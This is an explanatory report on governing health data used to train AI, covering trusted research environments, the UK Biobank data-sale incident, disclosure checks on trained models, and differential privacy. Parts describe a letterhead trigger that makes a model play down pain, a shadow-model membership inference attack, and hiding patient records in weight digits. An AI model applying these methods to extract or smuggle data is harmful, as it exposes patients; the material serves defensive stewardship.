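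Hospital data could have the same structure. Suppose one hospital's discharge letters carry its own letterhead and routinely play down patients' pain. The hospital tests a model trained only on its letters and finds no problem in other tasks. A developer then adds similar letters from 20 other hospitals, and the model learns to play down pain whenever that letterhead appears, even in tasks unrelated to discharge. This example is hypothetical and the experiments used fairly small models, but the steward still has good reason to test the model trained on the developer's complete mix, with and without features peculiar to its own records, such as the letterhead.

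### Coverage, labels and exclusions in health data

For a clinical model, a steward's most useful influence is over which patients the model serves well. Suppose that 95% of the records behind the admissions model come from one group of patients and 5% from another, in whom the same drug has different effects. The model is right for 87% of the larger group and 67% of the smaller one (invented figures). Its overall accuracy is:

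0.95 × 87% + 0.05 × 67% = 86%

A developer could truthfully advertise 86% accuracy, although the model is wrong for a third of the smaller group. If the records had left that group out, the developer would have reported 87%, and nobody would have known how badly the model worked for those patients. The steward can prevent this by requiring a minimum number of records from each group and separate accuracy results for each. If a group has too few records, the steward can limit its approval to patients from the groups that have enough.

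Labels, the outcomes that a model learns to predict, need as much attention as coverage. "Admitted to hospital" is an imperfect measure of serious illness because it also depends on whether the patient could get to a hospital and whether there was a bed. A patient who dies at home counts as not admitted. If this happens more often in remote areas, the model will underestimate the risk to people there, and a health service that relies on it may send them less help. Adding more records of the same kind would only reinforce the error. The steward could instead link the records to death registrations and require the developer to train the model to predict admission or death.

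Exclusions can distort a model even when the steward has good reasons for them. In Foresight's training data, for example, patients who had withheld their GP records seem to arrive in hospital without ever having seen a GP. A steward should respect the opt-out but also ask how the model performs for people with incomplete histories.

Data minimisation can create a similar problem. If the steward withholds patients' ethnicity, the developer cannot check whether the model works equally well across ethnic groups, and the model may still pick up much of this information from postcodes and diagnoses. To protect privacy without hiding the result, the steward could keep the ethnicity column and run the test itself.

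### What to require before approval

A steward's requirements should cover both the data and the trained model. It can specify which patients the records must represent, which fields and cases to leave out, and which outcome counts as correct. It should then require tests of the model that the developer actually intends to use:

- **Accuracy by group.** The developer reports results for each group of patients, including those with incomplete records, and the steward sets a minimum for each.
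- **Effect of exclusions.** If the steward removes data to prevent an ability, the developer measures that ability with and without the removal, as Moonshot did.
- **Behaviour outside the task.** For a chatbot, the tests include questions unrelated to medicine, and vary the names, headings and instructions that distinguish the steward's records.
- **Choices under conflict.** If the model is supposed to follow a rule, the tests include cases where breaking it would be cheaper or more helpful to the user, and score what the model does rather than what it says about the rule.

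A model can pass all of these tests and still be useful to an insurer, who needs the same prediction as the hospital. The records show who fell ill but not who will later use the model, so choosing among them cannot teach the model a norm such as "not for insurance pricing".

The developer could add an input for the purpose of the request, and train the model on invented examples to give a score when the purpose is "bed planning" and refuse when it is "insurance". But the insurer would fill in the purpose itself, so it could enter "bed planning". Training works slightly better for a chatbot, which can learn to refuse requests that mention premiums. The insurer could still avoid the word "premium" and ask for the patient's chance of going into hospital next year, which is an ordinary clinical question.

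## Keeping the records inside a secure environment

A steward's decisions about purposes and training data have little effect if developers can get the records some other way. If someone copied the table of 5,000 patients out of a TRE and sold it to an insurer, the insurer could train its own admissions model and use it to set premiums. It could do this without agreeing to a purpose limit or having a committee review its plans. A leaked table is also worse than a single leaked model because the insurer could use the table to train many other models.

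This is a realistic worry. In April 2026 the research charity UK Biobank learned that people were offering its volunteers' records for sale on a Chinese shopping site.

### How a TRE works

Before a researcher gets an account to train the admissions model in a TRE, staff check who she is, whom she works for and whether she has completed the required training. Our Future Health, a British study that also collects volunteers' health data, adds a review of the country where researchers and their organisations are based (*The 5 principles that keep our volunteers' data safe*). Once she has an account, she logs in with a password and usually a second proof of identity, such as a code on her phone.

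The researcher's account opens a workspace on the steward's servers. She can see the workspace on her laptop but can't copy files between the two. The workspace doesn't have unrestricted internet access, because a program that did could send the whole table to another country in seconds. This is inconvenient for AI developers, who are used to downloading software and pre-trained weights and asking an online chatbot for help with their code. If the researcher pasted patients' rows into the chatbot, the rows would leave the secure environment. Stewards can reduce the inconvenience by keeping approved copies of common software inside the environment.

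Staff check anything else she wants to bring in. They look for malicious software and for data that could help her identify patients, such as a list of names and dates of birth to match against the pseudonymised records. Pre-trained weights are hard to inspect, so staff rely largely on knowing where the file came from.

The system logs what a researcher does in the secure environment. Staff can use the log to spot an unusually large export or to reconstruct events later, but it can't stop her from misusing the data.

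To take a file out, she puts it in an "airlock", a holding area where staff carry out the output check. Our Future Health's staff check these files by hand and release only findings that are effectively anonymised. The earlier controls depend heavily on this check, because isolating a workspace achieves little if its users can export any file they make. UK Biobank's platform had user vetting, training and monitoring, but no output check.

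### UK Biobank's move from downloads to a platform

UK Biobank opened its data to researchers in 2012. Approved researchers downloaded pseudonymised records to their own computers, as was normal at the time. Their institutions signed a Material Transfer Agreement, agreeing not to pass the data on and to delete it when the project ended, usually after three years.

UK Biobank (2026), a report by the charity's Oversight Committee, explains how this fitted the Five Safes. The agreement, in which researchers promised to meet strict security requirements, counted as the "safe setting" in place of a secure facility. Staff checked for "safe outputs" by reviewing researchers' publications, so they looked at outputs only after researchers had written them up.

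The charity began building a cloud platform in 2020, mainly because the genome sequences of all its volunteers would take up petabytes (millions of gigabytes), too much to send to researchers. The platform opened to all researchers in September 2021. Nobody could download the whole-genome sequences, but researchers kept downloading most other data for nearly three more years.

In mid-2024 UK Biobank adopted a "platform-by-default" policy, which required nearly all researchers to work on the platform. By then it had supplied downloads to more than 4,000 projects. It marked every file it provided on the platform as non-downloadable, including those in thousands of existing workspaces. But researchers still needed to take out their results for publication, so the files they created were not marked. If a researcher copied participants' rows into a new file, the platform would treat it as her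 results and let her download it. The rules and the compulsory training prohibited this, but nothing prevented it.

UK Biobank knew about the gap. It had agreed with NHS England and the government in 2025 that GP records would not be available on the platform until an output check was in place. It began looking for a supplier of an automated check in February 2026, two months before the listings came to light.

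### The listings on Xianyu

On 14 April 2026 an anonymous researcher emailed UK Biobank to say that its data was for sale on Xianyu, a consumer marketplace owned by Alibaba. Staff found more than 160 listings that seemed relevant, from about 100 sellers. Most offered help with analysis or statistics that were already public, but three appeared to offer participants' records:

- One listing described records on all 500,000 participants, including diagnoses. UK Biobank traced it to a project at the Second Xiangya Hospital. The project's lead researcher said that a postgraduate who was not registered on the project had used a colleague's login.
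- Another came from a project at Tongji Hospital. A temporary employee, also unregistered, had got in through a registered researcher's account.
- The third included a screenshot that UK Biobank traced to a project at Beijing Chao-Yang Hospital. The dataset behind the listing, however, turned out to belong to a different project, led by another hospital in Shanghai. Nobody has explained the mismatch.

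UK Biobank believes that in all three cases someone altered the data and then exported it from the platform. It could trace the listings by matching the codes that stand in for participants' names with those it had supplied to particular projects. Even a screenshot could be enough to make a match. This method would be much less useful against a model trained on stolen records, because the model's weights need not contain any of those codes.

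Alibaba removed the listings with support from the British and Chinese governments, and UK Biobank believes that nobody bought data through them. However, a firm working for UK Biobank obtained an extract of participants' records linked to the Tongji listing, so at least one seller had records to supply. UK Biobank does not know the sellers' motives.

The whole account depends heavily on what the hospitals told UK Biobank, which UK Biobank could not independently verify. All five members of the Oversight Committee also sit on the charity's own committees, and the Oversight Committee's secretary is the charity's general counsel. The report is still fairly frank. It includes an outside risk expert's view that UK Biobank might never have known about the sales without the tip-off, since its own monitoring had missed all of the listings.

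### The closure and the nine recommendations

UK Biobank suspended the platform on 23 April, at the government's request, and emailed 28,582 researchers to tell them. It then wrote to about 425,000 participants, everyone it could still contact. By 22 May, 276 of them (about one in 1,500) had asked to withdraw, and 158 had confirmed.

This number is far smaller than the million people who opted out of NHS Digital's plan for GP records, but the two groups are hardly comparable because UK Biobank's participants had volunteered, unlike NHS Digital's patients. Leaving also does nothing about a copy that somebody has already stolen, so a participant could be very worried and still see little point in withdrawing.

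The committee made nine recommendations:

1. Tell a standing committee of the board about serious incidents within 24 hours.
2. Be able to contact every participant on the same day.
3. Commission an outside review of the charity's own systems.
4. Review the whole process for granting access, including tougher sanctions.
5. Set up a security team to look for misuse and for data posted online.
6. Get downloaded copies deleted, and audit the results.
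7. Stop participants' records from leaving the platform, with a manual output check first and an automated one later.
8. Commission research into the risk that someone could identify participants, taking new AI models into account.
9. Reconsider how much risk the board is willing to accept.

The sixth and seventh matter most for AI training because they deal directly with copies of the records. The first two would have spared participants from learning about the sales from the news, but they would not have stopped any data from leaving.

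### What the agreement achieved and what an output check would have stopped

The Material Transfer Agreement gave UK Biobank grounds to ban the hospitals and demand that they delete their data. It may also have kept many other institutions honest, since a research hospital has a lot to lose from a ban. But the penalty fell on the hospitals, whereas any money from a sale would presumably have gone to the individual sellers. A temporary employee who never expects to use UK Biobank again has little reason to fear losing access to it. (The ICO is separately looking into whether a third party committed a crime.)

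UK Biobank also says that in 14 years of sharing data, it knows of nobody who has identified a participant without that person's cooperation. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the charity learned about the sales only when someone told it, and a person who privately recognised a neighbour in the data would have no reason to report it.

An output check would probably have stopped the exports. A file with a row for each of 500,000 people looks very different from a table of results, and even a simple program could flag it. Stronger identity checks might have helped less. The platform uses multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity, but a registered researcher can supply that proof for a colleague.

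The committee goes too far, though, in concluding that such an incident "should no longer be possible" once the check is running. The Second Xiangya project had also downloaded data legitimately in earlier years, and someone there could have sold that copy without using the platform. A thief could also photograph the screen, or hide records inside a file that appears to contain something else.

Trained models are especially hard to check. Until the closure, a researcher could apparently have trained a model on the platform and downloaded the weights as her results without anyone examining them. The committee sees "a reasonable prospect" that someone could prompt such a model to reproduce participants' records. Checking files for rows of data would not detect this, so weights need separate tests.

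### Recalling copies that have already left

UK Biobank had a problem with stray copies well before the Xianyu listings. Journals commonly require researchers to publish their analysis code, and some researchers accidentally uploaded participants' data with it, mostly to GitHub, the largest site for sharing code. UK Biobank pursues these postings, but a takedown notice covers only the copy it identifies, and others may have downloaded the data by then. UK Biobank also found exposed data on Software Heritage, an archive that preserves public code in case the original disappears, and which can therefore keep a mistake available after the researcher has corrected it.

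The committee's solution is to leave researchers with no downloaded data to post by mistake, which requires UK Biobank to recall more than a decade of downloads.

| Who may have a copy | Approximate number | What UK Biobank can do |
|---|---|---|
| Projects still running on downloaded data | 1,200 in April 2026 | Require deletion as each project ends, the last by April 2027 |
| Institutions whose agreements have expired without confirmed deletion | 700 | Insist on deletion, audit them and refuse new access |
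| Institutions exempt from the 2024 ban on downloads | 200 | Let the exemptions lapse, typically at the end of 2026 |
| People who copied data from a public website or an unauthorised user | Unknown | Ask websites to remove any copies it finds |

Some of the 700 institutions may have deleted the data and forgotten to report it. UK Biobank now has a good way to get them to reply. In *UKB-RAP*, a message to researchers, the charity's chief executive (Collins, 2026) announced that only institutions that had met their obligations, including deleting data for finished projects, would regain access to the platform. This should work well on a university with other projects waiting, but a hospital that has finished with UK Biobank can ignore it.

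The agreement allows audits, which can go further. An auditor can search a university's servers and find a forgotten folder, but she can't show that no former student has a copy on a memory stick at home. Recall is therefore good at reducing the number of careless copies but poor at recovering those that someone wants to keep. It also doesn't undo training that has already taken place.

### What the closure cost researchers

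The closure cut off analyses that were still running. Researchers told UK Biobank about missed thesis deadlines and funded projects at risk of missing milestones, and UK Biobank's *Ongoing closure of the UKB-RAP* acknowledges "serious consequences for researchers". UK Biobank also stopped adding new data to the platform. The next release should come in the first half of 2027, according to its *When will there be any new data releases?* (2026).

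UK Biobank initially told researchers to expect the platform back in early May. According to UK Biobank's *When will the UKB-RAP re-open?*, it later planned to reopen the platform in phases from September, provided that outside experts confirmed it was secure and the bodies that supply health records approved. The new controls would also restrict uploads from untrusted sources.

On 22 October Collins announced that an independent security firm had passed the platform. Caixin's *闲鱼泄露健康数据事件溯源 英国生物银行将加强审查* (2026), a report in the Chinese business press, said that UK Biobank was waiting for official approval in mid-November. By then the closure had lasted longer than the six-month extension Collins had promised every project. The University of Manchester's *UoM UK Biobank Users Dec meeting* (2026) invites users to a 16 December session on the "staged reopening".

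Under Collins's plan, researchers can analyse data when they return but cannot at first download any results. The next step is a manual output check with limited capacity, followed by an automated check that he hopes to have by early 2027. The committee's detailed timetable is slower, with the automated check fully working between April and June.

UK Biobank had put off manual checking because it would need more than 80 full-time staff. If each cost £50,000 a year (an invented figure), the total would be £4 million, or about £140 for each of the 28,582 researchers. Hiring and training the staff would take time, and researchers would still have to wait for their files. Even so, this seems a smaller burden than shutting every researcher out for more than six months, and UK Biobank could have introduced manual checks gradually from 2024.

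The closure stopped further exports from the platform, which improved protection, but it also affected the wrong people to some extent. Researchers who had moved to the platform, as UK Biobank wanted, lost their access, while those with a valid older agreement could keep working on their downloaded copies. This gives researchers a reason to keep a copy next time, which is the opposite of what the committee wants. Reopening the platform earlier for analysis alone, with every download blocked, would have reduced that incentive, provided the block was reliable.

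### The genomic data guidance and oversight after approval

An expert quoted by the Science Media Centre called preventing downloads of participants' records the most important change, because it fixes a weakness "built on trust". The expert is right about downloads, but UK Biobank had largely moved researchers onto a platform in 2024 and the data still got out, so that move was not enough by itself.

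On 2 July 2026 the British government published guidance for the holders of human genomic data that it funds. The Department of Health and Social Care's *Safeguarding UK human genomic data* (2026) sets out how they should decide on requests, what security to apply and what to consider when an applicant is abroad. The Health Research Authority's *Our response to new guidance on safeguarding UK human genomic data* (2026) says the guidance relies on secure data environments and the Five Safes, and calls it timely after the concerns about UK Biobank.

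The guidance makes it harder for a large genomic database to keep treating a signed agreement as a safe setting. But its scope fits the Xianyu case poorly, because the listings, as UK Biobank describes them, offered tables of health data. Whole genome sequences were the one kind of data UK Biobank had never let researchers download. A steward that holds both kinds should protect the tables with the same controls as the genomes, since a developer can train a useful model on diagnoses alone.

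Checking whether stewards follow such rules is a separate task. HDR UK's *How to strengthen health data research following the UK Biobank incident* calls for independent oversight and accreditation. This is sensible, and HDR UK's own experience with Foresight supports it.

Inoue (2026), in *Ethics of Health Data Infrastructures*, uses the UK Biobank case to argue that stewards rely too much on review before access. Inoue would keep that review but add oversight, in proportion to the risk, for as long as people are using the data, and would hold institutions responsible for what happens to the data later.

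UK Biobank already had a form of continuing oversight. Every institution filed an annual report confirming that it was complying with the agreement, and staff checked that published papers matched the approved project and that their authors were registered researchers. These checks can catch a team that openly departs from its plan, but they are nearly useless against someone selling data, because that person will not report the sale.

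Continuing oversight therefore works much better inside a TRE, where staff can see what researchers do as well as what they declare. If a team approved to study heart disease loads every participant's full record, staff can see this and ask why, which they could not do if the team were working on a university's own computers.

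## Deciding whether a trained model may leave

Staff at a TRE can watch what researchers do with patient records, but researchers often ask to take their trained models with them when a project ends. The staff then have to decide whether a model could reveal anything about the patients. They can check a table by counting the people behind each cell, but for a model they have to work out what somebody could learn by examining or querying it.

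### Why a model is harder to check than a table

TREs already release the coefficients of a regression, the numbers that describe how age or medication affects admissions, with few checks because statisticians class them as "safe statistics". Each coefficient summarises all the patients, and adding one patient changes every coefficient slightly, so nobody can compare the coefficients with and without her and read off her record. A model's weights also summarise many patients, but Ritchie, Tilbrook and colleagues explain in *Machine learning models in trusted research environments* why staff can't assume the weights are safe for the same reason.

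A very large statistical model might have a hundred coefficients, while an AI model may have millions of weights in a file that no person can read. Some models also store actual records. A "nearest neighbour" model predicts whether a patient will go into hospital by finding the most similar patients in the training data, so it has to keep their records, and anyone who receives the model also receives those records.

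Other models can memorise a patient without storing her record. Suppose only one patient in the table of 5,000 is 97 and takes a certain drug. No general pattern explains her admission, but training can still reduce the error by adjusting the weights to fit her alone. Nobody can see this in the weights, because each weight affects the predictions for many patients.

The model file may also contain more than weights. Mansouri-Benssassi, Rogers and colleagues (2023) note in *Disclosure control of machine learning models from trusted research environments (TRE)* that some software saves the names of the data columns, or the state of training so that a researcher can resume it later. Staff can remove most of this fairly easily.

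Records that a dishonest researcher has hidden in the weights are harder to find. Foresight has 243 million weights, and a table of 5,000 patients with ten numbers each holds only 50,000 numbers. She could store the whole table in the last digits of about 0.02% of the weights, and the model's predictions would hardly change. Rounding every weight before release would destroy data hidden this way, though she might find a way to hide it that survives rounding.

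### What an attacker can learn from a model

Researchers call an attempt to get personal information out of a model an attack. The main kinds reveal different things:

| Attack | What it reveals | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Membership inference | Whether a given person's record was in the training data | A job applicant was a patient at a psychiatric clinic |
| Attribute inference | A further fact about someone in the training data | The attacker knows a patient's age and medication, and works out her diagnosis |
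| Model inversion | An approximate copy of a training record | A blurred but recognisable face |
| Extraction of training text | Passages that the model has memorised | A chatbot completes a real discharge letter |

Membership inference usually relies on the fact that models tend to be more confident about records they were trained on. An attacker who doesn't have the training data can practise on models of her own:

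1. She trains several "shadow models" on similar data, so that she knows which records each one has seen.
2. She trains another program to tell, from a shadow model's predictions, whether it has seen a record.
3. She enters the record of the person she is interested in into the real model, and applies that program to the result.

She therefore needs to know a lot about the person already. An employer might know an applicant's age and sick leave dates, but would rarely know her blood test results.

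Releasing a model's weights allows both "black box" attacks, in which the attacker can only send queries and study the answers, and "white box" attacks, in which she also has information about how the model works inside. That information normally makes the attack more effective.

A British project called GRAIMATTER studied these risks for eight months in 2022. Its *Recommendations for disclosure control of trained Machine Learning (ML) models* (2022) concentrates on membership inference, because membership can itself be sensitive and an attacker who knows that someone is in the data can infer more about her. This focus makes sense for a psychiatric clinic but less for Foresight, whose training data covered most people in England, so learning that somebody was in it reveals almost nothing. For a model like that, staff should worry more about whether a user who enters the first half of a patient's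 history would get back the real second half.

Attribute inference is easy to confuse with ordinary prediction. If a model correctly predicts that a patient has diabetes, it may have memorised her record, or it may have learned that people of her age on her medication usually have diabetes. In the second case, it would be just as accurate about a similar person outside the training data. A fair test therefore compares an attacker's success on patients in the training data with the same attacker's success on patients outside it, and only the difference counts as a leak.

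People disagree about what counts as a privacy breach. According to Ritchie and colleagues, computer scientists tend to measure how often an attack succeeds, while trusted research environments (TREs) and statisticians want to prevent anyone from even believing they have identified someone. A reporter who wrongly recognises a politician in a model's output could damage public trust as much as one who is right.

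### Differential privacy and the limit it sets

Differential privacy is a way to train a model so that no single patient affects it much. Imagine training the admissions model with one patient's record and then again without it. Training involves chance, so either version of the data could produce many different models. The training method is differentially private if, for every set of possible models S:

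P(model is in S, with her record) ≤ e^ε × P(model is in S, without her record) + δ

The same must hold when "with" and "without" are swapped. The number ε (epsilon) limits how much her record can change the probabilities, and δ (delta) is an extra allowance, ideally close to zero.

This also limits what an attacker can do. Any method of attack amounts to a choice of S, namely the models that would lead the attacker to conclude that the patient was in the data. The probability on the left is then her true positive rate, the share of members she correctly identifies. The one on the right is her false positive rate, the share of non-members she wrongly names as members. So:

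true positive rate ≤ e^ε × false positive rate + δ

The false positive rate matters because an attacker who says "member" every time identifies every member and learns nothing. The overall success rate can also mislead, because an attack that is right 52% of the time, barely better than chance, might still be close to certain about a few unusual patients. A more useful measure is how many members an attacker can identify while labelling very few non-members as members.

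The table uses a false positive rate of 0.1% and ignores δ. Its last column is for an attacker who tests 105,000 people, 5,000 of whom were in the training data. She would wrongly identify about 100 of the other 100,000 as having been in it.

| ε | Most members she can catch | Share of the people she names who are members, at most |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.11% | 5% |
| 1 | 0.27% | 12% |
| 4 | 5.5% | 73% |
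| 8 | 298%, so no limit | 98% |

At ε = 1 she correctly identifies at most about 14 of the 5,000 members, and she can't tell them from the 100 people she has wrongly named. At ε = 8 the formula gives a limit above 5,000, so it rules nothing out. Exchanging "with" and "without" in the condition lowers the limit to 99.97% of members, which is hardly better. A developer that advertises "differential privacy" without giving ε has therefore said very little about how well members are protected.

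These are upper limits on what any attacker could achieve, even one who knows every other patient's record. A real attack on a model trained at ε = 8 may well fail, but the steward would have to test the model to find out, because the mathematics no longer guarantees it.

A steward should also ask what the ε protects. If it covers each hospital admission rather than each patient, a patient with 20 admissions could face an ε of 20 when the developer reports 1. The ε also adds up across releases. If a steward retrains a model every year to respect opt-outs and releases five versions with an ε of 1 each, the total ε could be 5 against someone who has all five versions, which raises the ceiling from 0.27% to almost 15%.

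### What the protection costs in accuracy

Software that trains a model this way usually limits how much any one patient's data can change the weights at each step, then adds random noise to the change. This hides individual patients but also makes real patterns in the data harder to learn.

Small groups lose the most accuracy under differential privacy, as a simple count shows. The standard way to publish a count with differential privacy is to add random noise that averages 1/ε in size. At ε = 0.1, the published count is typically wrong by about ten patients, which is an error of 0.2% in a group of 5,000 but 50% in a group of 20. Training a model is much more complicated, but it has the same difficulty, because a pattern that only a few patients share looks much like the influence of those few patients.

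The loss of accuracy therefore depends heavily on the data, and one study's figure is not a safe guide to another model's loss. A steward could ask the developer to train the model with and without the protection, inside the TRE, and report the accuracy of both for each group of patients. If overall accuracy falls from 86% to 85% but accuracy for the smaller group falls from 67% to 58% (invented figures), the overall figure hides most of that group's loss. The steward might then prefer a larger ε and stricter control over who receives the model.

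### How British TREs test a model

Mansouri-Benssassi and colleagues interviewed 14 British TREs and six in other countries, and found that none had mature procedures for checking AI models. Some relied partly on manual checking, which is close to useless here because a checker can't tell whether a model is safe by looking through its weights.

GRAIMATTER recommended that TREs attack the model themselves before releasing it. Staff keep some patients' records out of the training data and see whether an attack can tell those patients from the ones the model was trained on. Suppose they train the admissions model on 4,000 of the 5,000 patients. The model's confidence is above a certain cut-off for 400 of those 4,000 (10%) and for 10 of the 1,000 held back (1%). An attacker who guessed that every patient above the cut-off was in the training data would have a true positive rate of 10% at a false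 positive rate of 1%.

This result can also expose a false claim. At ε = 1 and a false positive rate of 1%, the true positive rate can be at most about 2.7%. The result is above that limit, so if the developer says it trained the model at ε = 1, it has almost certainly made a mistake somewhere.

The example also shows a weakness of testing on small datasets. A false positive rate of 0.1% among 1,000 patients is one patient, so staff would have to base the measurement on a single person. Rare disease registries have the fewest patients to test with, and their patients are the easiest to recognise.

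GRAIMATTER could not offer a general pass mark because the safe level varied with the dataset and the type of model. Staff needed several tests and an expert to interpret them. GRAIMATTER also produced "safe wrappers", code that researchers can build into their own programs to make leaks less likely, but recommended testing models built with them too. Checking a model is therefore more expensive than checking a table, and a small TRE may have to hire outside experts.

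The University of Dundee's Health Informatics Centre (HIC) has turned this approach into a two-part routine, described in its *Disclosure control of AI/ML models*. In the risk assessment, staff check that the researcher understands the risks, that the training data was properly pseudonymised, and that any third party has signed the right documents. In the model assessment, a technical expert carries out white-box attacks, using another AI model designed for the purpose, and reports the risk as numbers. HIC bases its decision on the worst case. It also asks for the model's accuracy and file size. An unexpectedly large file may contain stored records. HIC can refuse to release any model.

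HIC applies the same checks when a researcher wants to move a model between two projects inside its own TRE, because the second team may not have permission to see the first team's data.

Software now does part of this work. In a project called VISTA, the secure data environment for the East of England tried out SACRO-ML, a program that checks whether trained models could reveal information about people in the training data. The project also produced a risk assessment toolkit for reviewing AI projects before they start. In a report on the project, Clarke concludes that such checks can fit into real research without disrupting it, though users need clearer guidance. A steward deciding whether to rely on the software would also want to know how many unsafe models it misses and how many safe ones it flags.

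The newest proposal, *How to safely RELEASE-AI models* (Crespi-Boixader, Li and colleagues, 2026), covers the whole life of a project. Its 28 recommendations are grouped into six phases: design, governance, development, evaluation, disclosure control and release. Each recommendation specifies who is responsible, such as the researcher or the TRE's staff, and whether they "must", "should" or "could" follow it. Projects are also sorted into tiers by how likely an attack is and how much harm a leak would do. A model trained on psychiatric records would get closer scrutiny than one that predicts demand for hospital beds.

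Starting early is the framework's best feature. If staff first hear about a nearest-neighbour model when the researcher asks to export it, they have to reject months of work. At the design stage, they could have told her in five minutes to choose another kind of model.

All these tests have two limits that matter especially for generative models. First, GRAIMATTER focused on popular kinds of model and data, and listed images, genetic data and transfer learning (which includes fine-tuning) as needing more work. Ritchie and colleagues set large language models aside as less suitable for TREs, yet Foresight, which is built like one, was already training in NHS England's environment in 2023. Second, a test shows only that the attacks staff tried have failed. Someone may invent a better attack later, when the steward can no longer recall the weights. Differential privacy with a small ε has an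 advantage here because the privacy limit it sets also applies to future attacks.

### Stewards that forbid release and stewards that decide case by case

Given this uncertainty, some stewards keep all models in rather than test them. The UK Longitudinal Linkage Collaboration, which links long-running health studies to other records about their participants, lets researchers bring AI models into its TRE but never take them out. The rule covers every type of model and every intended use, because weights might contain sensitive information about participants.

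The rule is easy to enforce and cannot fail because a checker missed something, but it is blunt. A regression with five coefficients is, mathematically, about the simplest neural network there is, and researchers have published such regressions for decades. UK LLC's policy doesn't define the boundary between statistical models and AI models, so staff will sometimes have to draw an arbitrary line. The ban also prevents researchers from testing a model on another hospital's patients unless that hospital can bring its data to the model, and doctors have little use for a model that hasn't been tested elsewhere.

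Dementias Platform UK, which provides data for dementia research, decides case by case whether a trained model may leave. *Enabling AI Research within a Trusted Research Environment* (Hotchkiss, Squires and Thompson, 2025) describes how the platform developed a risk assessment with researchers, data owners and members of the public. A model must pass this assessment before the platform will consider releasing it. The platform can instead host the model, which prevents white-box attacks because outsiders never get the weights.

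| Steward | May the model leave? | What decides it |
|---|---|---|
| UK LLC | No | A blanket rule |
| HIC | Sometimes | Paperwork and attacks on the model |
| Dementias Platform UK | Sometimes | A risk assessment, with hosting as an alternative |
| US National Institutes of Health, for generative models | Only to other approved users | The status of the model as a data derivative |

Deciding case by case whether a model may leave is better for a steward that can afford experts. If a steward can't afford them, banning all models from leaving is more honest than relying on a test that nobody on the staff can interpret.

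### The NIH rule on data derivatives

The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) controls large collections of human genomic data. Researchers who use them sign an agreement not to pass on the data or any "data derivative", meaning something made from the data that the agreement treats the same way. In March 2025, NIH's notice *Protecting Human Genomic Data when Developing Generative Artificial Intelligence Tools and Applications* classified generative models trained on this data, including their weights, as data derivatives.

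Researchers may still train such models if NIH has approved the use. They may share a model only with collaborators whom NIH has also approved, and they must not keep it when the project closes. They can ask to renew an expiring project so they can continue using the model.

This approach spares NIH from having to test whether a model leaks data, because everyone who may have the model has already agreed to protect that data. It also limits to some extent what people do with the model, since NIH approves users for particular research. For example, a recruiter couldn't lawfully get the weights even if the weights revealed nothing about anybody.

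The rule names only generative models, although a model that outputs a single probability can also be vulnerable to membership inference. The wider agreement may cover such a model, but researchers would have to work that out from the general definition of a derivative.

NIH's *Request for Information on Responsibly Developing and Sharing Generative Artificial Intelligence Tools* (2025) called the rule a pause, promised guidance on how researchers could keep and share models, and asked for suggestions by 16 July 2025. NIH has since published the comments it received, but apparently not the guidance. In December 2025, NIH (2025) proposed a broader policy on which kinds of human data need controlled access. *Immediate*, Harvard Medical School's list of regulatory changes up to mid-November 2026, still shows that proposal as under consideration and includes no new rule for AI models. The pause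 has therefore lasted some 20 months.

NIH has made similar changes to other terms. Its *Update to Standard Language for Developer Terms of Access* (2026) covers people who build and maintain NIH data repositories and related tools. It requires them to destroy all data derivatives when their access ends and forbids them to sell any.

### Objections about reproducibility and wasted work

Deleting a model makes the research harder to check. Suppose a team reports that its model predicts heart disease from genomes with 86% accuracy, then closes the project and deletes the weights. Another approved team can request the same data and repeat the training, but it will get a slightly different model, because training usually starts from random weights. If its model reaches only 80%, nobody can tell which team made a mistake. The American Medical Informatics Association (AMIA, 2026) has urged NIH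 to explicitly support reproducible AI development within controlled-access environments.

Retraining also wastes money and computing power, which matters little for a small model like Foresight but much more for one that takes months to train. The people who gave their genomes also lose something if the most useful product of their data disappears at the end of a grant.

The delay itself has drawn a complaint from the Broad Institute, a large genomics research centre in Massachusetts. Its response to the proposed access policy, published in NIH's *Compiled Public Comments on the Request for Information*, said that blocking AI, or leaving the rules ambiguous, effectively prevents researchers from making the best use of the data. It asked NIH for an AI policy immediately. The complaint overstates the notice's effect, since approved researchers may still train models. But it is hard to plan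 a three-year project around a model that the team may have to delete at the end.

In the same collection, the Association of American Medical Colleges asked NIH to apply its proposed policy to derivative datasets only where someone has identified a security or privacy risk. For models, this would mean testing each one, as HIC does, rather than treating them all alike. NIH would then need many more experts and would have to settle on the pass mark that GRAIMATTER couldn't find.

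NIH could answer much of the criticism more simply by keeping finished models in its own controlled-access repositories, under the same agreement as the data. Approved researchers could then check and reuse the models after the original project closed, and nobody else would get the weights. The repositories would have to store some large files, as they already do for genomes.

### Checking the intended use

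Like the output check, all these tests cover what a model reveals about the patients but not what the recipient will do with it. Ritchie and colleagues acknowledge that a model's intended use brings its own risks, but leave them outside the scope of their paper.

Differential privacy protects the patients whose data trained the speech model, but however small the ε, it doesn't protect a job applicant whom a recruiter scores with that model. If protecting the patients made the model less accurate, the applicant would face more mistakes.

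Because everything that leaves a TRE has to pass the output check, GRAIMATTER suggests that staff could also use the check to ask whether the intended use still matches the one they approved, and it provides draft forms for this. Its example is a model that helps an emergency department decide which patients to see first. The health board that commissioned the model may want to share it with other boards, so reviewers should consider that possibility before training starts and again when the model is due to leave.

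Such a check would catch a researcher who openly says she now plans to license the speech model to employers. UK LLC can check more than stated plans because its models never leave, and its staff regularly audit whether researchers are keeping to the project they described. Once a model has left, the steward has only the form, which records what the researcher intended on the day she signed it. A year later, she may have founded a company and sold it, along with the model's weights, to a recruitment firm.

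## Binding later users by licence, contract and sanction

The hospital's contract for the speech model doesn't bind a recruiter who never signed it. To bind the recruiter, the hospital needs an obligation that applies to anyone who later obtains the weights, and a licence may provide one. A licence is a permission, usually with conditions, and it matters to anyone who would break the law by copying without it.

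### Who needs permission to copy weights

Licences work well for ordinary software because copyright covers the code. Someone who copies a program and ignores the licence's conditions has no permission, so the owner can sue her even if they never made an agreement. If no legal right covers a model's weights, a stranger who finds them online needs nobody's permission to use them, and the licence is only an offer of a contract, which she can ignore.

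Lawyers disagree about whether copyright covers weights. Copyright generally requires a human author, as a US appeals court confirmed in *Thaler v Perlmutter* (2025), and nobody chooses the millions of numbers that training produces. The counter-argument is that developers choose the data, the design and the training settings, much as a photographer chooses a scene and leaves the rest to the camera. Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues (2026), in *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain*, consider the law fairly settled for applications that include a model, because courts have enforced the conditions of open-source licences. But those cases concerned code that people had written, so they don't show that copyright covers weights.

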